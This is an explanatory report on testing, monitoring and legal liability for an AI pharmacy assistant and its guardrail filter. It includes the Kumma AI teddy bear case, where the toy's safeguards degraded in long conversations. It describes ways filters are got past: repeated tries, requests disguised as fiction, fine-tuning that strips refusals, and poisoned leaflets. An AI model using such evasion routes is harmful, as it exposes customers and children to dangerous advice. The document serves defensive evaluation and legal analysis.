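If each try has a 1% chance of getting past the software's safeguards, a person who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 0.1% per try, the chance is almost 10%. Real tries aren't independent, because sending the same sentence again may produce the same refusal every time, while a person who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner. Limiting the number of tries helps in either case. If the software passes a customer to a pharmacist after three blocked messages, the 63% chance falls to about 3%, provided the customer doesn't open a new account.

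Neither calculation covers a new kind of attack. Both start from a failure rate for the kinds of requests in the test, and a larger sample only measures that rate more precisely. Sangfor's filter had F1 scores of 77 to 94 on six general tests in the spring of 2026, but it caught only 42.6% of requests for help with gambling, a category that its training hadn't covered. These requests used ordinary wording and didn't look like attacks. After retraining, the filter caught 98.9%. Ming and colleagues note that such gaps are found mainly through customers, for example when a bank notices requests that the filter let through.

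### The decision and the record

The pharmacy should compare its tolerable rates with the unfavourable end of each margin of error. If the assistant passes on parcel questions but not on medical ones, the pharmacy can launch it for parcels alone and send medical questions to a person. This keeps most of the benefit, since many customers only want to know where their order is.

False positives can also rule out a launch. At a false-positive rate of 8.8%, the filter would block about 88,000 harmless requests a month, more than four times the tolerable number. If a pharmacist took three minutes to answer each one, the work would take 4,400 hours a month, or about 28 full-time jobs. The rate is probably lower for parcel questions than for questions about medicines, so the pharmacy should measure the two rates separately before it rejects the filter. It might be able to skip the filter for messages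 that contain only an order number.

The record should contain the version of every component, the test cases, the tolerable failure rates and the date the pharmacy set them, all the results, and the names of the people who decided. It should also explain why they accepted each remaining failure, because a colleague judging next year's update will need those reasons and a court may too.

### Reviewing live conversations

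After launch, the pharmacy needs logs that let it reconstruct any answer. The logs should include the customer's message, the leaflet passages the search found, the versions of the model and the filter, the filter's scores, the answer and any action taken. These conversations reveal people's illnesses, so only a few employees should have access, and the pharmacy should delete the logs once it no longer needs them.

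Reading conversations at random rarely finds harmful answers. If 5 of 1,000,000 requests a month end in a harmful answer and a pharmacist reads 2,000 of them, the chance of seeing one is about 1%. With 132 harmful answers, the chance is still only 23%. The pharmacist should therefore spend most of the reading time on conversations that are more likely to contain problems, such as those with filter scores just below the threshold, long conversations about painkillers, and answers that a customer complained about. The pharmacist should also read some blocked messages, to see who is being turned away, and a few random conversations, because problems may appear where nobody thought to look.

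Sometimes the company's promises to customers don't allow anyone to read their messages. *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), tested whether a second model could find a filter's mistakes in that situation. The second model receives the message and the filter's verdict, and predicts whether the verdict is right. As in Fomin's stricter test, the researchers held out each of 13 public datasets in turn. They used three downloadable filters as stand-ins for commercial ones.

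| Filter | Verdicts that were right | Best second model's accuracy in predicting which were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

Assuming that every verdict was right would give the score in the middle column, and the second model improved on that by 11 to 26 percentage points. All the results in the last column come from GPT-5.4, which OpenAI hosts, so the pharmacy would have to send its customers' messages to OpenAI to use it. Phi-4, a smaller model that the pharmacy could run on its own servers, added 7 to 15 points.

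The pharmacy couldn't use these predictions to calculate its filter's error rate. The researchers could obtain probabilities only from the smaller models, and even the best of these probabilities were off by an average of about 21 percentage points on a new dataset. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the method is good for ranking verdicts from most to least doubtful but not for estimating overall accuracy. They suggest accepting the most trustworthy verdicts and sending the doubtful ones to a stronger automatic check. With the best rankings, they could accept 24% to 36% of a filter's verdicts and keep the error rate among those accepted to 10% or less.

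The ranking may be less useful for the pharmacy's traffic than in the study, where the filters were wrong roughly a third of the time or more. If the pharmacy's filter misses 10% of harmful requests, it lets through 100 of them a month, along with roughly 911,000 harmless messages. A second model that wrongly flagged 1% of those harmless messages would raise more than 9,000 false alarms. With the Granite filter, the method also brought no improvement on the only dataset made up entirely of harmless prompts, and most of the pharmacy's traffic is harmless too.

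For companies that can't show the text even to another model, the researchers tried replacing each message with a noisy string of 3,072 ones and zeros. This protected privacy, but at the same 10% error rate, they could accept only 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of the other two filters' verdicts.

### When to test again

The pharmacy should repeat its tests after any of the changes that can invalidate earlier results, such as new instructions or another round of fine-tuning. It also needs to notice when its customers change. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, studied this problem for filters that detect abusive comments. Their system compares recent comments with older ones in five ways:

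- the overall wording;
- the amount of abuse aimed at particular groups;
- how uncertain the filter is;
- how much abuse it predicts;
- how much abuse it misses.

A large enough change in any of these triggers an update. The researchers found that the more specific measures picked up risks that a comparison of overall wording missed. A few hundred messages about a dangerous new way to take a painkiller would hardly change the average wording of a million requests.

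Updating the filter mainly on its likely mistakes and on borderline cases also worked better than leaving it alone. Its detection rate for abusive comments rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from the same site, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on a different and harder dataset. But the researchers measured missed abuse using existing human labels. A live system has no such labels, so the pharmacy would have to wait for its reviewers or rely on less accurate signs. More alarms also mean more false alarms. If each of the system's seven thresholds independently had a 5% chance of being crossed by accident in a given week, there would be a false alarm in about 30% of weeks. The pharmacy could respond to most alarms by reading a sample of messages, and run the full test only when the sample suggests a real problem.

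| What happens | What the pharmacy does |
| --- | --- |
| A supplier changes the model or the filter | Repeats the fixed test questions and adds new ones |
| The share of blocked messages moves well outside its usual weekly range | Reads a sample of the blocked messages before changing anything |
| More filter scores fall close to the threshold | Looks for a new topic or a new way of writing |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Writes 50 medical examples of it and runs them |
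| A reviewer finds an answer that could have killed someone | Stops medical answers at once and investigates |

The filter may be the part that changes most often. Sangfor's retraining system dealt with a new threat roughly every four days in the spring of 2026. In each round, staff confirm the threat and describe it with at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. The system then generates around 4,000 training examples and trains a new filter on these and on the material from earlier rounds. It releases the new version only if the F1 score for the new threat is at least 95 and no earlier threat's score has dropped by more than 5 points. Because each version starts from the same base model, the company can discard a bad update completely.

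A customer still has to test these updates. The gambling update raised the score for that threat to 98.6 but lowered the score on OpenAI's public moderation test from 77.8 to 73.8. The release rule didn't cover that test, and it would have allowed a drop of that size if it had. A pharmacy whose harmful requests resembled those in the public test would have received a slightly worse filter, and its old threshold might no longer have been right.

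The system also looks for threats that nobody has named yet. It collects messages that are unusually different from everything in the training data, sorts them into groups, and passes a group to the staff once it has 30 members. The pharmacy would struggle to do this alone. If customers tried a new kind of attack five times a month, the pharmacy would need half a year to collect 30 examples. A vendor that sees the traffic of many companies could collect them much sooner, which is a good reason to report every miss to the vendor.

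### Incidents and withdrawal

If a reviewer finds a dangerous answer, the pharmacy should first contact the customer, who may be about to act on it. It should then save the logs, send the exact request to the suppliers of the model and the filter, and inform the authorities where the law requires it. It should also search the logs for similar requests, since the reviewer probably saw only one of several.

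Someone at the pharmacy must have the authority to switch off the assistant without calling a meeting, even on a Sunday evening. At 132 harmful answers a month, a week's delay would mean about 31 more. The pharmacy could stop only the medical answers and keep parcel tracking, or return to the previous version if an update caused the fault. It shouldn't switch the medical answers back on until the repaired system has passed the test it failed and a new one on the same subject.

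### The AI teddy bear

An AI teddy bear called Kumma shows how a company can get into trouble by building on another company's model. FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, sold the bear for $99. It had a microphone and a speaker, and by default used OpenAI's GPT-4o to hold conversations. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought the bear and three other toys and published its findings in November 2025.

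*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bear behaved markedly differently in short and long conversations. When researchers raised a mature topic early on, it tended to give a little information and change the subject. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sex in graphic detail and introduced topics that the researchers hadn't mentioned. It also told them where to find knives, pills and matches in a house, while advising them to ask an adult.

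The bear's step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from a different model. FoloToy let users choose other models through a web page, and the researchers had selected one from the French company Mistral. Some later accounts omit this detail. The OECD's public incident record, *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), includes a summary, labeled as AI-generated, that attributes the match instructions to GPT-4o. The record also describes the instructions as given to children, whereas Murray and colleagues report what the bear told adult researchers.

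Long test conversations with the finished toy would have caught the main failure. FoloToy had reason to run them, because OpenAI had written in August 2025 that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", and it didn't allow children under 13 to use its models. A list of harms for a teddy bear would obviously include sexual conversation with a child. The researchers didn't report how often long conversations went wrong, but even if only one in ten did, 30 test conversations would have had a 96% chance of revealing the problem. FoloToy would also have had to repeat the tests with every model that users could select. The pharmacy has to do the same if its software switches to a backup model when the main one is down.

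Outsiders can't tell which tests FoloToy ran before the launch. According to R.J. Cross of PIRG, quoted in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from ai toy companies*, toy companies could have "easily spotted" many of the problems if they had looked harder. A filter alone would not have been enough evidence of safety. Common Sense Media (2026) tested several AI toys that all had guardrails for sensitive topics, yet 27% of their outputs were unsuitable for children.

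Miko 3, a small robot also in PIRG's test, seemed to keep no memory of earlier questions, so researchers couldn't lead it gradually towards a forbidden topic. This limit made it a dull companion, and the robot still told a supposed five-year-old where to look for matches. A pharmacy could use a milder limit by starting a new conversation, or bringing in a person, after a set number of messages about medicines.

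FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys after the report. In the same week, its supplier, OpenAI, suspended the company for violating its policies, as OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reported. FoloToy later changed the bear after an internal safety audit, according to Combs (2025), and put it back on sale. At that point, Futurism couldn't establish which model the bear used by default. Futurism's later article *Model Behavior* reported that FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI maintained that it had revoked the company's access.

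PIRG tested the bear again in 2026, along with other chatbot toys. The bear now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Another toymaker, Alilo, had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after its plastic bunny failed in 2025. The bunny failed again, and its safeguards again weakened as the conversations went on. Both companies had announced a review after the first test, so no one could tell from the announcement whether the repair had worked.

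Shops have begun to withdraw such toys. In November, Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had removed products that PIRG had flagged. On 3 December, Ulanoff (2026) reported in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that Amazon was removing many more and introducing safety checks of the kind it might normally require for fire extinguishers and life jackets.

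## Product liability for a system built from other companies' components

If the pharmacy's AI assistant tells a customer to take three times the safe dose, she can claim compensation under strict product liability without showing that anyone was careless. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If the same defect caused the same injury, a pharmacy that read every page of the model card and ran 3,000 test requests owes her as much as one that tested nothing. Careful checking still reduces injuries and gives the pharmacy evidence to use against its suppliers.

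The EU's product liability rules come from *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. A separate EU law on AI liability won't follow soon, because the Commission formally withdrew its proposal for one on 6 October 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*.

### Dates and late countries

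The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, but a May 2026 correction changed it.) The old rules still apply to earlier products unless someone substantially modifies them, in which case they count as new. A pharmacy that launches an assistant in November 2026 and retrains it in January 2027 could bring it under the new law.

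Each member state must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The table shows their progress as of August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

| Progress in August 2026 | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
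| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since finished its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and published on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria is almost certain to be late, because its government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Some of the other countries may have caught up since August, though the five in the last row had the most left to do.

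If a country has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a customer there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The courts will keep applying the existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. Januschewsky advises software companies to prepare as if the new rules already applied, which is sensible for a pharmacy that sells across borders.

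### Who counts as a manufacturer

The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's phone or on a remote server. A free assistant also counts if a company offers it in the course of business. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one made, or presents themselves as the maker by putting their name on it. The pharmacy develops the assistant and puts its name on it, so the pharmacy would struggle to argue that the model's developer is the real manufacturer.

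The pharmacy might argue instead that a wrong dose is only information, which the directive's recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The argument is weaker for software that composes an answer to one customer's question, because the customer's complaint is about how the software works. Under the recitals, a manufacturer also remains liable for harm if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Until a court rules on a chatbot, the pharmacy shouldn't count on winning this point.

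The model and the guardrail classifier are components, meaning items that a manufacturer builds into its product or connects to it. If a defective component makes the assistant defective, the customer can claim from the pharmacy, the component's manufacturer, or both. Their liability is joint and several, so she can collect the full amount from whichever company is easiest to sue.

For a downloaded model, the pharmacy alone may be liable. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the recitals, a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software, but the software's maker is not. A large developer that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services might not qualify for this exemption, but the text doesn't settle that case.

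### Defects and covered damage

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how people can be expected to use the product, including careless use and the behaviour of children. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line telling customers to check the assistant's answers would not be enough to protect the pharmacy.

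If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a guardrail classifier fits the description well. One missed message doesn't automatically make a classifier defective, because the court must weigh all the circumstances and no classifier catches everything. But if a vendor sold a classifier to pharmacies and it missed most questions about overdoses, a court could reasonably find it defective.

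It's less clear how a court would treat an assistant that is usually right. The pharmacy could show that its assistant makes fewer dosing errors than its staff did. The customer would reply that people expect a pharmacy's software to get the maximum dose of a common painkiller right every time. The directive doesn't specify whether the court should judge the assistant's average performance or the single answer, and the error rate the pharmacy considers tolerable doesn't settle the question either.

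The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was used only for work, and loss of data, unless the data were used even partly for work. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage and the financial caps on liability for personal injury are gone. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

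The directive does not cover pure financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, though other laws may. If the assistant wrongly cancels a customer's order for heart medicine and she pays more elsewhere, she has no claim under the directive, but she may have one if she goes without the medicine and ends up in hospital as a result. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses themselves. Those losses also fall outside the directive.

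### Evidence and presumptions

A customer knows almost nothing about how the assistant works, so the directive lets the court order the pharmacy to disclose relevant evidence once she has shown that her claim is plausible, perhaps with a screenshot of the answer. This evidence could include the test results, the vendor's replies and the reasons for accepting each remaining failure. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

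The recitals extend this to documents that the company has to compile specially. Covington (2025), in a comparison updated in August 2026, found that national drafts differed on this point. Denmark's would let courts order companies to compile such documents, while Finland's would only let courts decide how a company presents evidence it already has. Reed Smith also warns that many EU countries don't protect a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. A court could therefore see an email in which an in-house lawyer calls a failure rate worrying.

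The pharmacy may have more trouble getting evidence than the customer does. If she sues only the pharmacy, the developer is not a party to the case, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The pharmacy might then be unable to get the developer's test reports unless its contract gives it a right to them.

In some situations the court presumes part of what the customer would otherwise have to prove.

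| Situation | What the court presumes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company doesn't disclose the evidence it has to | The product is defective | The pharmacy refuses to produce the filter's scores |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product is defective | A triage assistant lacks the logs that the AI Act will require |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product is defective | Asked for the maximum dose, the assistant gives ten times the right number |
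| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm | Liver damage follows an answer that overstated a painkiller's safe dose |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the model gave the answer |

The last presumption suits AI systems particularly well because the recitals list machine learning as one reason proof may be too difficult, and the customer doesn't have to explain how the model works internally. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", so the presumption may be easier to obtain in those countries.

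The pharmacy can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, if its log shows that the assistant gave the correct dose and the customer misread it, the pharmacy can rebut the presumption based on an obvious malfunction. It has reason to keep good records for a long time, because a customer has three years to sue after she learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue normally ends ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Test records don't have to contain anyone's conversations, so the pharmacy can keep them for the whole period without storing its customers' medical questions.

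### The defence that the defect lay in an unchanged part

A manufacturer of a defective product can avoid liability if it proves one of the exemptions in Article 11. These exemptions don't include reasonable care or reliance on a supplier's tests.

A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer of the modified product. It is exempt from liability, however, if it proves that the defect relates to a part its modification didn't affect. Suppose a pharmacy bought a finished assistant and rebuilt only the order system so that the assistant could issue refunds. If the assistant then stated a wrong dose, the pharmacy could argue that its modification hadn't affected the medical part.

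The pharmacy in the running example built its own assistant. It is the original manufacturer, and its liability expressly includes defective components within its control, so it can't use this exemption for the assistant as a whole.

A company that fine-tuned another company's model could try to claim the exemption for the model alone, arguing that it only modified an existing product. But if the fine-tuning adjusted all the weights, no part of the model is unchanged. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but every answer depends on both the weights and the adapter.

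The original model's behaviour would be better evidence. If the original would have given 20 harmful answers a month and the fine-tuned model gives 200, at most one in ten of those 200 would have happened without the fine-tuning. Asking both models the customer's question would help to show whether the fine-tuning caused the harmful answer. Showing that it didn't probably wouldn't defeat the customer's claim, but it would help the pharmacy recover money from the developer.

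The pharmacy can't easily blame a later update either. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product came onto the market, but not if the defect lies in software or software updates within its control. Control includes updates from another company that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. If the guardrail vendor loosens its filter without telling the pharmacy, under a contract that allows updates, the pharmacy is probably liable for the result.

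An outsider's attack does not reduce what the pharmacy owes either. If someone plants false dosing instructions in one of the pharmacy's leaflets and the assistant repeats them, the pharmacy owes the injured customer full compensation, provided the assistant was defective. But the court can reduce the award if the injured person was at fault, for example by spending an hour tricking the assistant into giving an answer it had repeatedly refused to give.

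### The defence that the whole product's design was at fault

A component's manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to the instructions it received from that product's manufacturer. The pharmacy can't use this exemption against its customer, but its suppliers can, which would leave the pharmacy as the only company liable.

The guardrail vendor might argue that the pharmacy set the threshold at 0.9 instead of the recommended 0.5, or attached so many leaflets that the text exceeded the length limit. The developer might argue that its model refused dangerous questions until the pharmacy fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning on harmless data can easily remove refusals, so a court could well believe the developer.

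The pharmacy can check these arguments by testing each component separately. It sends the missed message to the classifier in the form the vendor's instructions describe, at the recommended threshold and without leaflets. If the classifier still misses it, the problem probably lies in the classifier. If the classifier catches the message alone but misses it with the leaflets attached, the vendor has a good defence, unless it knew about the leaflets and approved the design. The pharmacy should therefore describe its planned use to the vendor in writing before it buys.

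### The defence that science could not have revealed the defect

The third exemption, usually called the development risk defence, applies if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The European Union explains in the directive's recitals that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company knew. A pharmacist who has never read a paper on guardrail classifiers is therefore held to the same standard as a researcher who wrote one.

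Published failures will usually defeat this defence, which requires that nobody could have discovered the defect. Suppose the classifier misses a question about a fatal dose because the customer presented it as a scene in a novel. Bassani and Sanchez had shown in 2025 that disguising requests gets them past many classifiers, and Young's test pointed to similar trouble with new prompts. The defect is the classifier's general weakness with disguised requests, so the pharmacy could not rely on the fact that nobody had published this particular sentence. Someone could have found the weakness by testing the classifier on a few hundred disguised questions.

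Objecting that the studies tested other products would also help the pharmacy little, because a study of similar classifiers shows how to look for the weakness. A contract that forbids the pharmacy to test the classifier doesn't help either, since the standard concerns what science could discover, not what one customer was allowed to test. Young's paper can still matter despite its numerical errors, which make it poor evidence of exactly how often a classifier fails but don't make the weakness undiscoverable.

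The defence depends on the state of knowledge when the product came onto the market or while it was within the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still update its software still controls it. If an injury happened in June, a court could therefore hold a study published in March against a company that launched its assistant in January. How quickly a new result becomes accessible knowledge is open to argument, and nobody could expect the pharmacy to react on the day of publication.

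The defence might still work for a kind of failure that no existing test method could have revealed. Such failures are probably rare for a pharmacy, whose worst risks come from obvious questions about well-known medicines. A published failure can defeat the defence, but it doesn't prove that the assistant was defective. The customer still has to prove the defect or rely on a presumption.

The defence isn't available everywhere. According to Covington, Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden have kept it or plan to, some with exceptions. Finland's existing law doesn't include the defence, and neither does its draft law.

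### Recovering money from the developer or the vendor

After paying the customer, the pharmacy can claim a share from any other company liable for the same damage. National law determines the shares. The liability caps in the pharmacy's contracts can reduce what it gets back.

Suppose the pharmacy used a hosted model, paid the customer $2 million, and a court found the developer 40% responsible and the guardrail vendor 30% responsible. The pharmacy could claim $800,000 from the developer and $600,000 from the vendor. If its contracts capped those claims at $60,000 and $6,000, and the caps were enforceable, it would recover $66,000 and bear the remaining $1,934,000, although its own share was only 30%.

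Under Article 12, a company that builds another's software into its product can't recover from the software's manufacturer if the manufacturer was a small enterprise or microenterprise when it put the software on the market and the company waived its claim by contract. In the EU, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, counting linked companies. Many guardrail start-ups are probably that small, so the pharmacy should check the contract for such a waiver before signing.

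Leaving this rule out of national law may change little. Covington reports that the German and Slovak drafts omitted it, and that the German government considered it unnecessary because existing contract law already allows such waivers.

To recover anything, the pharmacy has to show which component failed, so it needs its logs and a copy of the original model. It should also check that its contracts require suppliers to help with a lawsuit.

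### Component-part liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and states differ on whether software is a product. In states where it is, the company that sells the finished product is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a supplier. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a case about faulty brakes, the California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of a complete car can't escape liability by tracing the defect to a part another company made.

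The supplier's own liability is narrower. Many courts follow a rule set out by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, in its 1998 restatement of product liability law. A component's seller is liable in either of two situations:

- The component itself is defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

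A screw manufacturer is therefore not liable merely because someone used its sound screws in a badly designed ladder. Likewise, a developer that publishes weights and has never heard of the pharmacy takes no part in designing the assistant. The customer would have to show that the model itself was defective, and the developer would reply that the pharmacy had altered it. A guardrail vendor whose engineers chose the pharmacy's threshold and wrote its policy would be easier to hold liable under the second rule.

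*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested this rule on a large AI supplier. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in a Florida federal court in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide. She alleged that Google had contributed to the underlying technology and had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

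In May 2025 the court let the claims against Google proceed on the theory that Google was a component-part manufacturer. It also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. That distinction resembles the European one between software and information, and would matter just as much to a customer who received a wrong dose.

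At that stage the court had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, and it decided only that they would support a claim if she could prove them. It did not find that the app was defective, that Google had helped to integrate a model, or that either company had caused the death. The case settled before the court could decide whether the evidence supported her theory of liability.

The order doesn't bind other courts, and the alleged relationship was unusually close. Character Technologies' founders had worked on chatbots at Google, and Google later hired them back. A company that only uses a model through an API would find it harder to make the same allegations about its supplier. But the ruling gives a developer a reason to be careful about helping customers design their products, which is unfortunate for a customer such as a pharmacy that needs the help.

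### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

In California, families and users have sued OpenAI over deaths and psychological harm they attribute to ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in San Francisco in August 2025. Seven more lawsuits followed in November. The claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility in the Raine case and argued, among other things, that the teenager had misused the product.

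The cases are now in a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge handles questions common to several lawsuits. Coordination saves time and avoids contradictory rulings, but it doesn't mean the claims are sound. A ruling that lets a complaint proceed wouldn't establish liability either. That would take a judgment after the parties had presented their evidence, and a settlement normally leaves liability undecided. Anyone citing these cases should check the court's docket for the latest order and note which kind of ruling it is.

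The California cases matter less to the pharmacy's suppliers than *Garcia* does. OpenAI made both the model and the finished product, so the courts don't need to divide responsibility between a developer and a downstream company. The cases matter to the pharmacy mainly for what the courts decide about defects. If a court held that a chatbot is defective because its safeguards weaken in long conversations, the same reasoning could apply to the pharmacy's assistant.

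### Whether a fine-tuner is a manufacturer or a user

Legal scholars disagree about whether the maker or the user of an AI system should bear strict liability, and a company that fine-tunes a model is partly both. In *Robot Liability* (2019), the German law professor Gerhard Wagner argued for concentrating liability on manufacturers, because they determine how an autonomous machine behaves and users mostly can't. The same year, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that, for some high-risk technologies, strict liability should fall on the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from the use. If there were two operators, the one with more control would be liable.

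Neither proposal was written for companies that fine-tune language models, but both arguments apply to them. The fine-tuner could be called a manufacturer because it chooses the training data, can destroy the model's refusals, and is the only company able to test the result before customers use it. But a pharmacy that uploads transcripts to a developer's fine-tuning service never sees the weights and may be unable to predict how the training will change them. In that case, it is more like a customer who changes a setting. Treating the pharmacy as the manufacturer could also let the developer escape responsibility for refusals that were fragile from the start.

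Under the directive, liability depends partly on whether a modification is substantial. Unless other product safety rules set a threshold, a substantial modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or raise the risk. The pharmacy's fine-tuning was far too small to make it the provider of a new model under the AI Act, but it could still count as substantial under the directive, because this test is based on risk. However, if the developer's risk assessment described how fine-tuning weakens refusals, the pharmacy could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore wasn't substantial.

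Someone who modifies a product is treated as its manufacturer only if the change was outside the original manufacturer's control, and control includes authorising or consenting to a modification. A developer that runs a fine-tuning service can hardly deny that it authorised the fine-tuning, so it would probably stay liable for a defect that results. It's less clear whether an open licence that lets anyone modify the weights counts as consent. Under the recitals, making a connection technically possible isn't consent, but a licence that expressly permits changes goes further.

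The dispute matters little to the pharmacy, which is the assistant's manufacturer because it built the assistant and put its name on it, however its fine-tuning is classified in law. It matters more to a hospital that fine-tunes a model only for its own staff. Januschewsky thinks that just using AI internally, like a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, doesn't make someone a manufacturer. That is probably right for the tax adviser, but the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and a hospital that retrains a model to suggest doses comes much closer to doing that.

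## Negligence when a guardrail's weakness was already known

An injured customer may need to claim negligence where strict liability doesn't apply, for example against a clinic that only uses someone else's assistant, or in an American state that doesn't treat software as a product. She then has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a study of the guardrail's weakness published before her injury may help her show this.

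As of early December 2026, no published judgment appears to have decided whether a company was negligent because its filter missed a harmful message. The best-known chatbot lawsuits have settled or are still pending, so lawyers have to argue from older cases about barges, radios and car wheels.

### What a published failure changes

In American law, a negligence claim has four elements, which Jaeger (2025) sets out in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*. European countries structure negligence claims differently but generally also require fault, causation and damage.

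| Element | Question in the pharmacy's case | What a published failure changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | Did the pharmacy have to take care not to injure this customer? | Very little, because a company that creates a risk of physical harm normally owes this duty anyway |
| Breach | Did it take the care that a reasonable company would have taken? | A lot, because the harm becomes easier to foresee and a better filter may have existed |
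| Causation | Would more care have prevented her injury? | Little, because a study of other messages doesn't show why the filter missed this one |
| Damage | What did she lose? | Nothing, though an American jury may award punitive damages against a company that knowingly ignored a serious danger |

Bassani and Sanchez showed in 2025 that disguised requests get past many filters. That finding makes it much harder for a pharmacy to argue that it had no reason to expect its filter to miss a question about a fatal dose hidden in a fictional story.

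A published comparison can also show that the company had a safer alternative. In the ExpGuard study, for example, the downloadable filter WildGuard did far better on medical prompts than OpenAI's moderation service. A pharmacy would struggle to justify having chosen the OpenAI service to screen questions about medicines.

Relying on a vendor's score can become a breach of the duty of care once published research gives buyers reason to doubt it. Suppose a vendor advertises a detection rate of 91% on public prompts. A buyer could once have reasonably trusted that figure. Now that Young and Fomin have published much worse results for unfamiliar prompts, a careful buyer would ask how the filter performs on those.

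### What the company knew and what it should have known

A company can be negligent for ignoring a danger it knew about or for missing one that a reasonable company would have discovered. The test for missed dangers is less demanding than the one for the development risk defence in product liability, because the court asks only what a reasonable company in the pharmacy's position would have found out. A pharmacy that buys a filter to prevent overdoses can be expected to search for the product's name and question the vendor, but not to read every new paper on classifiers.

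It also matters whether the published weakness was in the exact version the company used.

| | The company knew | The company didn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakness in its exact version | Very hard to defend unless it fixed the problem, restricted the assistant or had a good reason to do neither | Depends on how easily it could have found out |
| Weakness in a similar product | It should have tested its own filter for the same weakness | Easiest to defend, unless most products of this kind have the weakness |

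Suppose the pharmacy has read only Young's result for Qwen3Guard-8B and uses the smaller version of that filter. The study doesn't prove that the smaller version has the same weakness, and its numerical errors are a reason for caution. But the pharmacy could write 200 new questions and test its filter on them within a few days, so it would be hard to justify reading the study and doing nothing.

An employee's knowledge can count as the company's. In the English case *Taylor v Rover Co* (1966), a worker was hurt by a splinter from a badly hardened chisel. The court held his employer liable because a senior workman knew the chisel had splintered before but left it in use. If the pharmacy's programmer had seen the filter miss questions about overdoses, the pharmacy might be unable to claim ignorance, even if its directors hadn't heard about it.

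### The cost-benefit test from Carroll Towing

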